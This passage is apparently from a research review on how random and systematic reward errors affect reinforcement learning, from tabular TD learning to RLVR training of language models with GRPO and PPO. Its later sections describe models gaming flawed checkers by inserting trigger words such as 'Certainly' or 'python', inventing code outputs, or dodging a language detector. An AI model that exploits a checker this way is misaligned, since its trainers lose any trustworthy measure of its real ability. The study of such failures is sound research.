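Rare losses are more worrying than rare wins. A shortcut might save 0.05 each time but cause damage of 1,000 once in 10,000 uses, for an average net loss of 0.05 per use. A learner that discards the rare reports of damage sees only the saving and takes the shortcut every time. Setting ε high as a precaution makes this worse, because the learner then discards more.

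Whether trimming removes a genuine reward depends on how rare that reward is within the record that the learner averages. A learner might reach a goal only once in 1,000 steps but receive a reward every time it does. A separate record for the final move would contain mostly genuine rewards, and trimming would keep them. Robust-TD pools products from all states, so it could lose the same reward.

### When most reports in a state are wrong

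A median of means fails in the shower that short-circuits the robot's reward sensor, just as a plain median does, because every report there is false in the same way. The theorems for robust averaging assume that each report has the same small chance of being false, wherever it comes from. If the shower is one of 1,000 equally common states, only 0.1% of all reports are false, but all of them come from the shower. Maity and Mitra point out that the attacker in their model controls what the false reports are, but not when they occur. A rater who always scores a room 0.2 too high is also outside the model and produces no outliers to trim.

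If a sensor misreads 90% of the 0s in one state, surrogate rewards can correct it only if the learner knows that rate. A majority vote would get the reward wrong. If the sensor always reports 1, the confusion matrix has no inverse, and even knowing the exact rates doesn't help. Otherwise, someone has to measure the rate by checking the true reward on a sample of visits. Measuring a rate of 30% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 500 checks of true 0s in that state.

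## Does the difference between noise and bias show up in training language models?

Most reward-based training of language models uses policy-gradient methods. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and the algorithm makes the answers with better scores more likely. These methods do not learn a table of values, so the convergence theorems for tabular TD learning do not apply. The theorems still suggest a testable prediction that random errors in the scores should slow learning, while systematic errors should change what the model learns.

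Researchers have tested this mainly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker compares each answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on tests. The reward is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects.

### What carries over from TD learning

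GRPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, does not estimate values. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but a variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step.

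PPO usually learns a value function, called a critic, which estimates the final reward from the text written so far. PPO scores each token (a word or part of a word) by a weighted sum of the TD errors from that token onward. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) used PPO with λ = 1 and γ = 1 in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. As in TD(1), the sum is then the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before the token. That estimate is the same whichever token comes next, so an error in it makes the updates noisier without changing their average.

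Random checker errors rescale the reward by J = 1 − e₀ − e₁, where e₀ is the false-positive rate and e₁ the false-negative rate. Random flips had the same effect for the learner that chose between A and B. The errors also add a constant to the mean reward, but comparing answers within a group removes it, so the average update in Dr. GRPO is J times what it would be with a perfect checker. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Noise-corrected GRPO* and show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues model training as competition between ways of reasoning. In their account, the language model improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

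Rescaling is harmless only if nothing else competes with the reward. Training often includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting point, and checker errors do not shrink this penalty. In the simplest case, with a penalty of strength β, training ends at

odds of a correct answer = starting odds × exp(J/β).

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly before training, and β = 0.5. Training with a perfect checker raises its accuracy to 65%, but with J = 0.5 accuracy stops at 40%, however long training lasts. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO, in which accuracy still rises above its starting level despite random errors but settles below the level that clean rewards would give.

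### Experiments with random errors

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, on 57,000 maths problems. They flipped the rewards of all four answers to a random share of the problems. El Mansouri and colleagues trained smaller models and flipped the reward of each answer separately. MATH-500, MATH and GSM8K are sets of maths problems. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers after training.

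| Study | Model and test | False positives, false negatives | J | Clean rewards | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40%, 40% | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 74.3 | 48.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 |
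| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |

The first row is remarkable because this model started at about 5%. Training failed at a flip rate of 50%, where J is zero, as the theory predicts.

But J predicts the size of the loss poorly. At J = 0.3, one model lost 27 points and another almost nothing. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from their methods. Lv and colleagues report peak scores and used no KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues report final scores, used a KL penalty, and left out clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. These differences in method don't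 explain why two models trained in the same way differ so much.

The kind of error also matters at a given J. In Rad and colleagues' code-generation experiments, the clean score was 20.8. With J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation makes up for random errors. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with more and more answers per question, and the accuracy gap persisted. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that noise only slows learning. More answers per question make each update less noisy, but may not make up for the updates being smaller on average.

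The studies also disagree about flipping the rewards of single answers. Lv and colleagues argue that this only slows convergence and barely affects the final result, which is why they flipped whole questions. But Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 experiment on code by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered the score by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. This is probably because many groups contain only correct answers. Flipping every reward in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so GRPO makes no update, but flipping one of four gives that correct answer an advantage of −1.73. These updates average zero but add a lot of noise.

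Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning ability before training.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The most direct comparison of random and systematic errors comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started near 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to the checker and measured true accuracy separately.

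| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of up to 50% | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls |
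| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

For the two trigger words, Gupta and Joshi report 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. They also note that OLMo ended somewhat lower when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false negatives changed how the models answered, but the models still learned arithmetic because only a correct answer could earn a reward. When the checker rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. With a systematic false positive, a wrong answer can earn the full reward, so training reinforces that error, just as the earlier learner settled in B.

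Whether accuracy then stalls or collapses depends on what else the model writes along with the trigger. A model can write "Certainly" and still add correctly, but once nearly every answer contains the word, all answers in a group get the same reward and the model stops learning. With "python", the model learned to write code that it could not run, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse when they were frequent. When they were rare, they faded, because the answers that contained them were usually wrong and most wrong answers still got no reward.

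The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one comparison, one checker accepted wrong answers within some distance of the right number on either side, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but harmed the model more, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

With a perfect checker on every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. In experiments by Moya and colleagues, which included a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

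### Errors in real checkers

A checker that rewards the word "python" is artificial, but real checkers also make systematic errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested maths checkers on rewritten answers that were certain to be equivalent to the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Such false negatives do less harm than exploitable false positives, but correcting them still raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% in one study that the survey covers.

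Checkers that are themselves language models tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that a rule-based checker may reject 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3, while a single well-chosen token can make a language model accept a wrong answer. On MATH-500, their rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Their language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

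Cai and colleagues corrected the updates with estimated error rates, much as surrogate rewards do. When the errors depended on the answer's format, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain over the rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Without correction, Llama-3.2-3B's score on science questions outside the training task fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

The survey includes two cases in which false positives made training collapse. One language-model judge tended to approve phrases that usually open a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. False positives did much less harm in an experiment with incomplete code tests. The tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy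 on separate tests hardly changed, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The model apparently never learned to produce them systematically.

### Models that improved under random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards that ignore the answer and so should teach it nothing. They measured how far its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 49.4%.

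| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed level or got worse under the wrong and random rewards. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the coin flip. That exception fits the failure Lv and colleagues saw at a 50% flip rate.

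Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers did this, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, about 90% of answers or more contained code. This shift can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, code in 90% of answers would give 57.6% correct and code in all of them would give 60.9%, but training with the coin-flip reward led to 70.8%.

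In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping. Suppose each update can change a token's probability by at most 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit of 0.72 but not the upper limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore limits some decreases in its probability but no increases, and under random rewards a likely token tends to become more likely. The model's most common behavior then becomes more common, which helps if that behavior is good.

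*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, also support this explanation. The weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

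*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searched the network for layers that switch it from reasoning to recalling stored answers. But it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which largely assumes the explanation being tested.

Neither account explains every result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic task, where it hardly used code.

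The starting score is also in doubt. The same team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, almost as much as the coin flip did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several studies of this kind, including this one, underestimated how well the untrained models perform.

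Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) summarises a study by Zhu and Kang, who rechecked an earlier data set whose labels were supposed to be 100% incorrect and found that 16% were right. When trained on only wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 9 points lower on average over five benchmarks than when trained on clean ones. It also scored lower than when rewarded for format alone. Corrections designed for random noise did not prevent the damage. A wrong label is a systematic error, because it rewards the same wrong answer to a question every time. But a loss of 9 points is much smaller than the 29 points that correct rewards added in Shao and colleagues' experiment, so a model trained on wrong labels could still appear to improve a great deal.

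### When a learned score keeps rising

Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored correctness but was not random. Qwen-2.5-7B received 0.025 for each of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Its MATH-500 accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined, because the model kept revisiting its reasoning and ran out of space before giving a final answer. The reward helped while the phrases accompanied better reasoning, but did harm once the model produced them without it.

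Learned reward models, neural networks trained to score answers, can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment in which Agrawal and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters using a process reward model, which judges the steps of a solution. The process reward model's score served as the reward for the whole answer. The score rose, but the language model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

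*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked how such a gap develops. The training reward scored medical answers against a list of criteria, and a separate "gold" score stood in for true quality. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the training score rose to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern for learned reward models in 2023.

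A reward model's average accuracy is only a rough guide to how much its errors will harm training. On open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues found that a reward model with 85% accuracy trained Qwen-2.5-7B only slightly better than one with 75%, while one with 65% did much worse. These percentages measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but training can favour answers that the reward model overrates.

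### How far does the prediction hold?

The evidence only partly supports the prediction about random errors. Models trained with moderate random errors usually still improved, but in several experiments they learned more slowly and reached a lower final accuracy. A KL penalty or a limited training budget can explain some of these drops in accuracy. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B at J = 0.4 is still unexplained.

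Systematic errors redirected training most clearly when wrong answers could earn the full reward and the model learned to produce them. Systematic false negatives mainly changed the form of the answers, and false positives that the model could not trigger at will did little harm. For language models, then, it matters more whether the model can exploit an error than whether the error is biased.

The spurious-reward results make the other experiments harder to interpret, though they do not refute the prediction. If rewards assigned by coin flip can raise a model's score by 21 points, a good score under noisy rewards is weak evidence that the model learned from them. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.
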